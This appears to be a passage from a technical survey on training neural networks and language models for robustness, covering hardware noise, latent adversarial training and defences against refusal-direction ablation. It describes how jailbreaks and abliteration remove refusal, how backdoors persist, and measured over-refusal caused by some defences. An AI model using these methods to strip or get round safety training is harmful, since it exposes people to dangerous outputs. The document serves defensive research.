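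Jacobson and colleagues attribute SAM's poor performance at high noise levels to shrinking updates. SAM perturbs the weights in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which quickly drives training into flat regions. Gradients are small there, so training stalls before it finds a good solution. With ρ at 0.8, the largest constant value they tried on these photographs, accuracy at σ = 0.07 was 19.0%, far below that of ordinary training.

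Gradually raising the noise from zero reduced this problem. In the best schedule for random noise, σ rose linearly for a little over half of the training and then stayed constant. At a test noise of 0.07, the gradual increase added 3.9 points for random noise and 6.6 for SAM. At 0.02, it added less than one point for either method.

Training with more noise than was used at test time often gave higher accuracy than training with the same amount. At a test noise of 0.07, networks reached 59.4% accuracy after training at 0.07 and 61.4% after training at 0.08. At a test noise of 0.02, training at 0.02 or 0.05 gave the same result. The effect was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, where training at 0.08 gave 54.3% at a test noise of 0.05, compared with 48.5% for matched training. The network trained at 0.08 was less accurate on the training images under the same test noise, with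 68.5% against 78.8%, so the extra noise helped by reducing overfitting. The paper also derives an upper bound on the noisy test loss that can be lower when the training noise exceeds the test noise. Lowering this bound does not guarantee a lower loss, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

Training with strong noise (0.08) lowered accuracy without noise from 79.3% to 77.1%, whereas SAM with a small ρ raised it to 81.2%. On a simulated chip with accurate flash memory, ordinary training scored 79.3% and SAM with a rising ρ scored 80.8%. On a simulated chip with much noisier resistive memory, ordinary training scored 65.6%, SAM at most 68.4%, and training with random noise 74.3%. An engineer therefore needs to know roughly how noisy the hardware is before choosing a method.

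### Language models on analog chips

Repeating the full training of a large language model for analog hardware is rarely practical, so engineers adapt a finished one. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, did this at IBM with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with more than three billion parameters. The original model first generates 20 billion tokens of text. A copy then learns to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities on that text while running with noisy weights:

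w′ = w + γ · w_max · z

Here z comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and w_max is the largest weight in the same output channel. The copy does best with γ between 0.02 and 0.03. More noise lowers clean accuracy too much, and less leaves the model fragile. The program also rounds each layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits, as the chip would, and after every update it clips any weight more than a few standard deviations from zero.

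Büchel and colleagues tested the models by injecting simulated errors based on measurements of a 64-core chip. The table shows the models' average accuracy on nine benchmarks and their accuracy on one of these, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average, no noise | Average, noise | Mathematics, no noise | Mathematics, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.0% | 62.0% | 79.9% | 58.5% |
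| Phi-3-mini, adapted | 68.4% | 66.2% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.5% | 35.7% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, adapted | 43.2% | 40.9% | 36.3% | 30.8% |

Adaptation recovered about half of the average loss. This slightly understates its benefit, since only the adapted models also had to cope with 8-bit rounding. Adaptation also made results more consistent from one draw of noise to the next, which matters to anyone who programs the same model onto many chips. The standard deviation of Phi-3's mathematics score was 8.1 points for the original model and 1.0 for the adapted one. On perfect hardware, adaptation hurt the small Llama model most, lowering its mathematics score by nine points.

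Clipping seems to have contributed more than noise. In a shorter run on 10 billion tokens, Phi-3 averaged 62.9% under noise before adaptation, 65.4% after training with clipping alone, and 66.0% after training with both clipping and noise. The experiment did not include training with noise alone, so the two contributions might have looked different if noise had been added first.

Clipping the largest weights makes the chip's errors smaller relative to the small weights. Suppose a channel has weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the chip's errors are 2% of the largest weight. Each error is then about 0.02, or 20% of a small weight. Clipping the largest weight to 0.3 reduces the errors to 0.006, or 6% of a small weight. Clipping takes place during training so that the network can learn to make up for the lost 0.7 elsewhere.

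Hardware noise can also weaken safety training. Noise lowered the original Phi-3's refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 82.0% to 73.3%, but lowered the adapted model's rate only from 81.5% to 80.7%. The original Llama model's refusals did not fall under noise. Adaptation made the Llama model more cautious in general. Without noise, its refusal rate rose from 77.0% to 88.5% on harmful prompts and from 8.0% to 16.4% on harmless requests.

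The timing of the noise also matters. Büchel and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with noise during fine-tuning alone or during both an extra round of pretraining and fine-tuning. Under hardware noise, it averaged 83.3% with fine-tuning alone and 85.2% with both, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary model on perfect hardware. The extra pretraining helped most on tasks with little fine-tuning data. Phi-3's average when tested without noise was eight points lower if it had not learned from the original model's probabilities during training.

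The simplest rule for choosing layers is to add noise wherever the deployed model will have it. Büchel and colleagues added noise to the weight matrices that the chip would hold, but not to the attention calculation, because separate digital units perform it. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. It simulates analog hardware for the attention layers' weight matrices in all 16 blocks of a small Llama model, but in only the first six blocks of Llama-3-8B. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines noise training with attention distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's attention patterns.

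Adaptation does not change the way a language model generates text, which can itself amplify errors. A model that writes one token after another cannot take back a wrong token, so the mistake affects everything that follows. Feng and colleagues found that their diffusion model lost less accuracy under noise than Llama did. Their controlled tests supported the explanation that the model benefits from committing to words later, and ruled out the explanation that its many rounds simply average the noise away. In measurements using a cluster of 16 analog chips, diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. Combining a diffusion model with noise training might help further, since the two address different parts of the problem.

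### Training for flipped bits

Running digital memory at a lower voltage saves energy but causes some bits to flip. The share of flipped bits, p, rises exponentially as the voltage falls. Common error-correcting codes can't repair two or more flips in the same word of memory, and at p = 1%, a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of having that many.

A flipped bit can do far more damage than typical analog noise. If an 8-bit number represents a weight between −1 and 1, flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by less than 0.01, while flipping the highest changes it by about 1. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, trained image classifiers to tolerate such flips by combining three measures:

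- They chose a number format in which flips do less damage.
- They clipped all weights to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1.
- They flipped random bits in the weights during training.

The narrow range reduces the largest possible error from about 1 to 0.1, but the weights are smaller too, so the error is no smaller relative to them. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to redundancy, because a network without large weights has to rely on many small ones.

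With 8-bit weights, the resulting networks could run on roughly 20% less energy and lose less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With 4-bit weights, they could use about 30% less energy and lose less than two points. Training took about twice as much computation, according to the team's earlier paper, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), because each update used one pass with clean weights and another with flipped bits. Gradually raising the flip rate had no significant benefit, whereas gradually raising the noise helped in Jacobson and colleagues' experiments, so a gradual increase is worth testing for each type of error.

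Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on bit flips that a search had selected as the most harmful. This training reduced the error rate under up to 320 such flips from above 90%, the level of random guessing, to 26.2%. Training with only clipping and random flips also gave surprisingly good protection. The 26.2% figure holds only for the searches they used, and a better search might find more harmful flips.

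*Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* uses curvature directly in training. It reports that flipping a single bit can lower a network's accuracy by more than 10%, and by up to 99% in the worst cases. Low curvature should help against small changes, but the derivation above gives little information about flips that change a weight by a large amount. Language models may be harder to protect than the classifiers in Stutz and colleagues' tests, since some language models collapse after losing only three units.

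### How training can pass the test without making the network tolerant

If the noise has a fixed size, training can reduce its effect by enlarging the activations. Suppose a unit outputs 1 and receives noise with σ = 0.1, an error of 10%. If training multiplies the unit's output by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the network computes the same function but the error is only 1%. This is especially easy in transformers because they normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. If everything written to the stream is ten times larger, each layer still receives the same normalised values, and fixed noise in the stream has a tenth of the effect.

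Enlarging the activations protects against hardware noise if that noise stays the same size regardless of signal strength. But analog chips accept only a limited range of values, so they would cut off the enlarged activations. Large activations also don't protect against errors that grow with the signal. One remedy is to set the noise level σ to a fraction of the layer's typical activation and recalculate it as training proceeds. Comparing the size of the activations before and after training also shows whether they have grown.

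A network could also reduce the effect of weight noise by making all its weights larger. Jacobson and colleagues prevented this by scaling the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies the noise by ten. Training can still reduce the effect of the noise by shrinking the largest weights relative to the rest, but this also helps on a real chip, as the clipping example shows.

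A network can also adapt to one set of errors without becoming tolerant of others. Suppose a faulty bit on one chip always raises a certain weight by 0.5. Training can compensate by storing a weight that is 0.5 too low, which will be wrong on any chip where that bit works. Stutz and colleagues found that networks trained on the measured faults of one chip failed to generalize to other chips or voltages. Even raising the voltage, which only removes faults, can harm a network that relies on them.

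Training on predictable rounding errors causes a similar problem. Büchel and colleagues compared their adapted Phi-3 with a version trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Under chip noise, the adapted model averaged 66.2% and the rounding-trained model 60.6%. When they doubled the noise, the gap grew to 20.6 points. They conclude that the rounding-trained model had overfitted to one deterministic kind of error.

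The shape of random noise seems to matter much less. Jacobson and colleagues tested networks under Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than normal noise of the same spread. At the strongest level, networks trained with normal noise reached 68.0% and those trained with Laplace noise 68.3%, compared with 54.1% after ordinary training. Errors on IBM's chip grow with the size of the weight, but making the training noise grow the same way did not improve Phi-3's accuracy. Büchel and colleagues suggest that small weights need the most protection because their errors are largest relative to their size, and that fixed-size noise already protects them.

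## Training against the most harmful change to activations

Latent adversarial training prepares a network for the most harmful change of a limited size to its hidden ("latent") activations, rather than for the typical errors that random noise simulates. At every step, an inner loop searches for this change, and an outer loop trains the model to behave well despite it. Sharpness-aware minimization, from the previous section, applies a similar idea to weights.

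### Why random noise is a poor substitute

The small network from the first section computes y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃. Its output falls fastest in the direction of the vector (−2, −2, 1), which has length 3. The most harmful change of length 0.6 is therefore (−0.4, −0.4, 0.2), which lowers the output by 1.8. A random change of the same length typically moves the output by about 1, more than half as much as the most harmful change.

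Random changes do less harm, compared with the most harmful change of the same size, as the number of dimensions grows. The squared entries of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and a random vector favours no direction, so its squared overlap with any given direction averages 1/d. Its typical overlap is 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. In that residual stream, a random vector has an overlap of at least 0.1 with the most harmful direction less than once in ten billion draws.

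The table shows the effect on the loss if only one of 4,096 directions matters and the change has length 0.1.

| Loss along the harmful direction | Worst change | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 5 | +0.5 | ±0.008 |
| No slope, curvature of 100 | +0.5 | +0.0001 |

As the previous section showed, the slope's effect on the loss averages out over random noise. Only the effect of curvature remains, and it adds so little to the loss that training does almost nothing to remove the weakness.

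*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) showed that random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change before it alters a linear classifier's answer. Experiments on image networks agreed with the predictions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already extended this kind of result to nonlinear classifiers. Both papers study changes to inputs, but the geometry is the same for activations.

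Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, compared random changes to a language model's activations with changes found by search. They added changes of a fixed length while the model answered harmful requests. With 64 random directions, 17% of the answers were harmful. After two steps of searching for better directions, 72% were.

### The min-max objective

Let f be the part of the network up to a chosen layer, g the rest, and θ the weights of both. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

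min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ the right response, L the loss and δᵢ the change to the activations. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δᵢ to the input, giving f(xᵢ + δᵢ). Text can't be changed by small continuous amounts, so the usual equivalent for language models is to change the embeddings, the vectors that encode the input tokens.

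One training step for a chat model that should refuse harmful requests works as follows:

1. Run a batch of harmful requests through f and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Add δ to them, run the remaining layers, and calculate how the loss depends on each entry of δ.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
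4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about ten times.
5. Hold δ fixed and calculate the loss for the refusal the model should give.
6. Run ordinary requests without δ, calculate a second loss on them, and update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

For example, with a limit of 2.5, a change of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (1.5, 2).

Without the second loss, a model could do well by refusing everything. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried two versions of this loss. One trains the model on good answers to ordinary requests. The other, which generally preserved performance better, penalizes any difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the original model.

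Researchers choose the layer largely by trial and error. Casper and colleagues got their best results from early layers, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. Sheshadri and colleagues usually did better with four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. They changed only the activations at the request's tokens and chose ε by trying several values.

### Untargeted and targeted changes

In the untargeted form, which Casper and colleagues used, the inner loop raises the loss on the right response. It needs no example of the failure. In the targeted form, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks and unlearning, the inner loop steers the model towards a particular bad response ỹ:

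δ* = the δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

In their refusal training, the inner loop makes a harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the outer loop does the reverse.

An untargeted change can prevent a refusal by making the model write nonsense, so training against it may teach the model little about resisting changes that make it comply. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted training gave comparable or slightly worse protection against most attacks and much worse protection against two others, but it harmed general performance less.

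### Backdoors, jailbreaks and removed knowledge

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean data while applying harmful changes to the input, harmful changes to a hidden layer (latent adversarial training), or random changes of the same size to that layer. They compared the methods by their best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. By this measure, latent adversarial training improved resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than input changes did. Its advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small image patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature. Random changes never gave the best trade-off.

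The advantage was much smaller for language, at about 1% in a text classifier. In Llama-2-7B, latent adversarial training removed the same backdoors better than training against embedding changes on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger.

The targeted form did better on language-model backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A reward model scored their answers, with higher scores for safer ones. With the trigger present, one model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after the same training with changes to its activations. In the weakest case, the score rose from −4.6 to 0.0, compared with 3.9 when the trigger was absent, so some of the backdoor's effect remained.

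The table compares Llama-3-8B before and after two kinds of further training. It gives the success rates of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around refusal training, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The answer already begins with compliance | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
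| An automated search adds text to the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The last column combines changes to embeddings and hidden layers, so it does not isolate the benefit of the hidden-layer changes. In Llama-2-7B, embedding changes alone reduced the success rate of each of the six attacks to 4.3% or less, which left little for hidden-layer changes to improve.

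The third experiment removed knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from a model with seven billion parameters, then briefly retrained it on two examples of the removed material. Random guessing on the multiple-choice test gives 25% accuracy.

| Removal method | After removal | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.5% | |
| Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text | 37.4% | 63.0% |
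| Gradient ascent with latent changes | 26.9% | 55.4% |

Across two removal methods and two subjects, retraining on two examples closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model after removal without latent adversarial training and 59.9% after removal with it. Two examples can't teach a model a whole subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model, though latent adversarial training made it harder to recover.

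### What happens to the refusal direction

None of these tests damaged the finished model's activations. Casper and colleagues state that they train on internal changes to prepare models for unexpected inputs, not to make them resist such damage. A separate test is needed to determine whether the method also makes refusal survive ablation.

Removing a unit direction r from an activation vector h is the same as adding δ = −(h·r)r, a change of length |h·r|. Training against changes of length up to ε at one layer therefore covers directional ablation only at that layer, and only if |h·r| is at most ε.

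In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One had only its original safety training, and the other two had further training, one with embedding changes and one with untargeted changes at layer 4. They collected the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests and calculated how much of the variance in these differences the two leading directions explained. They then ablated each model's own refusal direction at every layer and sent the model 520 harmful requests.

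| Training | Leading direction | Next direction | Requests refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding changes | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent changes | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the difference in two directions and did not help refusal survive ablation. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it made the model more vulnerable than the original, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%), so the evidence supports only the conclusion that it did not help. Embedding changes clearly helped, at least in this model.

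They suggest that a single vector captures a representation more completely when the representation is concentrated. This may be right, since the direction from the latent-trained model also worked best against the other two models. But most of the extra concentration was in the second direction, and removing a single vector does not necessarily delete that direction.

The latent-trained model resisted ablation better when the direction came from the original model. A tester who reused that direction would have reported a gain in robustness that disappears when the direction comes from the latent-trained model itself.

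### Costs in compute and over-refusal

Searching for a harmful change to activations takes far less computation than searching for a harmful prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that training on jailbreak prompts requires a computationally intensive search at every step, whereas a continuous change to the embeddings can be found quickly using gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed 9 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while a method that searches for prompts needed 6,558 times as many.

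The inner loop still takes more compute than a fixed change. Each of its T steps takes one forward and one backward pass, so ten steps take 20 passes. Chen and colleagues measured 0.85 seconds per change, compared with 0.24 seconds for ablating the refusal direction, which the next section covers. Their own method optimizes 64 changes at once and takes 0.012 seconds per change, but uses about 64 times as much memory for activations.

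Over-refusal is the more serious drawback. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3-8B model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. But in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found that latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3-8B's compliance from 66.0% to 44.4% on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

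Chen and colleagues report that the targeted form raised over-refusal from 10.0% to 38.4% in Llama-3-8B, from 5.6% to 21.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.2% to 4.7% in Mistral-7B. All three increases are by a factor of almost exactly 3.86, and the three other existing methods in the comparison also show nearly constant factors across the models (3.0, 3.2 and 2.75). Separate measurements on three models would be unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures need independent confirmation. However, the result from Hu and colleagues also supports the conclusion that over-refusal rises substantially.

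To reduce excessive refusals without changing the training, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) proposes adding a calibration step while the model is running.

### Unforeseen failures and the limits of the search

The main argument for latent adversarial training is that developers cannot list every input that might make a model fail. Casper and colleagues argue that hidden layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form, so a change there can cause a failure even if nobody knows which input would. If a model behaved well under every change of length up to ε to its training examples' activations at one layer, it would also behave well on any new input whose activations at that layer lay within ε of a training example's.

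That protection covers only changes up to size ε, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ε is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. As with fixed-size noise, the network could also learn larger activations, which would make changes within a fixed limit matter less. Setting ε to a fraction of the activations' length, as Casper and colleagues did when comparing layers, prevents this. The inner loop may also fail to find the most harmful change within the limit.

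Latent adversarial training may also fail to protect against inputs far from every training example. Hu and colleagues found that, in Llama-3-8B, it lowered the success rate of an attack that automatically searches for text to add to a prompt from 39% to 9%, and the success rate of an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt from 99% to 1% or less. But prompts written by a diffusion language model still succeeded for 94% of harmful requests, compared with 98% before training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training on small neighbourhoods around a fixed set of prompts, which leaves out natural rewordings such as a translation or a change of tense.

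Chen and colleagues also point out that steering towards one fixed bad answer prepares a model for only one kind of failure. Their inner loop has no target answer. It optimizes several changes added at layer 10 to cause large, different shifts at layer 20, as measured by the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of shifts. Two shifts of length 1 score 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Training against these changes lowered Llama-3-8B's average harmfulness score on harmful requests disguised as programming tasks from 22.3 to 8.3, compared with 19.2 for the targeted form. They acknowledge that adding vectors still explores only straight-line changes near the model's ordinary activations.

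Hu and colleagues instead trained on a wider set of prompts, generated by a diffusion model, and searched for harmful changes to each prompt's embeddings. After this training, at least one of their five attacks succeeded for 36% of harmful requests, compared with 94% after latent adversarial training. With the new prompts but no adversarial changes, the figure was 88%, so the method needed both.

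## Training a model to refuse when its refusal feature is removed

Latent adversarial training has to search for a harmful change at every step. For refusal, researchers already know that deleting the refusal direction is one such change. Several newer methods delete this direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway.

### The refusal direction

The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

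r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests)

Each layer and token position gives one candidate refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes the two tests that Arditi and colleagues used to check a candidate. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it at every layer and token should make the model answer harmful ones. When Coalson and Hong ablated the direction in Llama3-8B, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response) rose from 2.5% to 92%.

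Anyone with a model's weights can make this deletion permanent by editing them, a practice called abliteration. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, found that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. These models run on users' own computers, so the original developers cannot see what people ask them.

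Jailbreak prompts can suppress the same direction without any access to the weights. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) reran successful jailbreak prompts on three chat models while holding the direction at its usual value for undisguised harmful requests. This disabled all four kinds of jailbreak they tried. Coalson and Hong ran a similar test on a version of Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training. One jailbreak reduced activity along the direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction lowered the attack success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. A model that can refuse without this direction should therefore resist many jailbreaks as well as abliteration.

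### Why several directions need not mean redundancy

Recent studies have found more than one direction connected with refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that models tend to refuse, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Some pairs were close to 0.

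This would make refusal redundant only if the remaining directions could sustain it after any one was removed. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction separately, then ablated a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that the models stopped refusing.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
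| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Unsupported tasks | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Ablating one well-chosen direction removed most of Gemma's refusal, though a tester who tried only the separate directions would have concluded that refusal was highly redundant. A single ablation can have this effect when the separate directions are similar to one another. For example, if 11 directions of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with each of them, so ablating the average removes 55% of the squared length of each. The earlier example of two copies that always change together and lie along one diagonal has the same weakness.

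The low figures for separate directions are less certain than the result for the mixture. Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table. When they analyzed finer features, they found a small group active across all 11 sets and many others specific to a few sets, which supports the idea of a common core. They also cite Prakash and colleagues, who found dormant "hydra" features that become active only when others are suppressed. These could provide some true redundancy, but evidently not enough to withstand the loss of the mixed direction.

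### ReFAT

Yu and colleagues introduced refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, which repeats these steps:

1. Every four training steps, compute a new refusal direction for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. Remove these directions while the model processes a random share of the harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse all the harmful requests, with or without the directions.
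4. Train it to answer harmless requests with nothing removed.

Yu and colleagues recompute the refusal directions as training changes the activations, because a direction computed at the start might no longer represent refusal later.

When they test a model, they do not set the activation along the direction to zero. They replace it with its average over harmless requests, m:

h′ = h − (h·r)r + m·r

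Here r has length 1. Suppose the activation along r averages 8 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones. Setting it to 0 would put the model in a state that neither kind of request normally produces, while setting it to 3 makes a harmful request look like a typical harmless one along this direction. Zeroing clearly degraded the model's performance in early experiments, probably for this reason. The same choice arises between zero and mean ablation of a unit. Yu and colleagues leave out the last term during training because computing it slowed training and improved results little.

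The table gives attack success rates, in percent, under this ablation.

| Model | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training without ablation | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

The model in the second row was trained on the same requests as the ReFAT model, so ReFAT's additional improvement comes from the ablation. ReFAT lowered Llama3-8B's MMLU score only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the model still answered about 97% of harmless requests that sound risky. ReFAT takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training.

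When the refusal direction was ablated, the ReFAT-trained Llama often began in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused. It still failed on some jailbreaks that made it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from requests in a wider range of languages and styles.

They also claim that removing the direction approximates the worst-case perturbation. They tested this by comparing it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most harmful. But this is a weak test, because random changes in so many dimensions do far less harm than changes a search can find.

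### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, which uses a single refusal direction computed before training and kept fixed. Each training step selects each layer with probability p, then each token within the selected layers with probability p, and removes the direction only at those positions. With p = 0.5, this affects a quarter of the positions on average, so the model can learn to rebuild the refusal signal in layers that are still intact. Some training examples also start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which teaches the model to stop partway through.

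Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama3-8B. Over-refusal is the share of 200 harmless requests that the model refused.

| p | Positions affected | Attack success under ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Mild ablation during training gave almost no protection, and most of the benefit appeared between 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, over-refusal rose steeply with little added protection. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5, but their main results list 0.2% for that setting rather than 3.3%, so results from the same setting can differ by a few percentage points.

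The method worked less well on Llama2-7B. Ablating the original model's refusal direction gave an attack success rate of 0%, but ablating the trained model's own refusal direction gave 36.9%. As with latent adversarial training, a test that reused the original direction would have missed the weakness.

Recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, raised the attack success rate on Llama3-8B to 75.8%. Xie and colleagues report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed tests of whether they could add and remove refusal. This conflicts with the ReFAT results, and it is unclear from either study which approach is better. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

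Three teams have ablated the refusal direction in Llama3-8B, with very different results.

| Team | Original model | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 53.3% | 45.0% | not tested |
| Xie and colleagues | 92.5% | 91.0% | 0.2% |
| Coalson and Hong | 92.0% | 51.5% | 16.0% |

The teams used different requests and judged responses differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues' ablation was much less effective against the original model (first row), so ReFAT's 10.4% looks better than it might have in the other two tests. DeepRefusal still gave substantial protection in the independent test, but far less than in its developers' own test. On Llama2-7B, however, it did better in the independent test (1.0%) than in the developers' (36.9%).

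*Abliteration-resistant tuning*, a method from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), trains a model against the most harmful ablation at each stage of training. It computes a direction at every layer and selects the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely. The method lowered the attack success rate under ablation from 93% to 49% in a model with no other defence. The paper presents it as an initial approach that developers can combine with other safeguards.

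### Changing the form of refusals

A different approach trains on longer refusals, without removing the refusal feature during training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that chat models are vulnerable because their refusals are short and nearly identical, which would concentrate refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then trained three models on these refusals and on helpful answers to 5,711 ordinary requests.

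To test each trained model, they computed new directions from it and picked the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent.

| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
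| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Ablation also damaged general ability more in two of the three trained models. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal had become spread out and entangled with other functions. An attacker would then have to accept a less capable model to get fewer refusals.

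The experiment does not show that the longer form caused the improvement, because it did not compare these models with ones trained on the same number of short refusals. Other results are mixed. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ordinary refusal training reduced Llama3-8B's vulnerability to ablation only slightly. But in Coalson and Hong's tests, refusal training that included harmful openings cut it from 92% to 2% without changing the form of the refusals.

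Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and argue that the trained models keep refusing because ablation reduces this distance less in them. That explanation is incomplete, because after ablation the distance was smaller in the trained Llama model (61) than in the original (83), yet the trained model refused far more often. The remaining difference must therefore lie along directions that the trained model uses to refuse, and total distance does not measure this.

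### Fail-closed alignment

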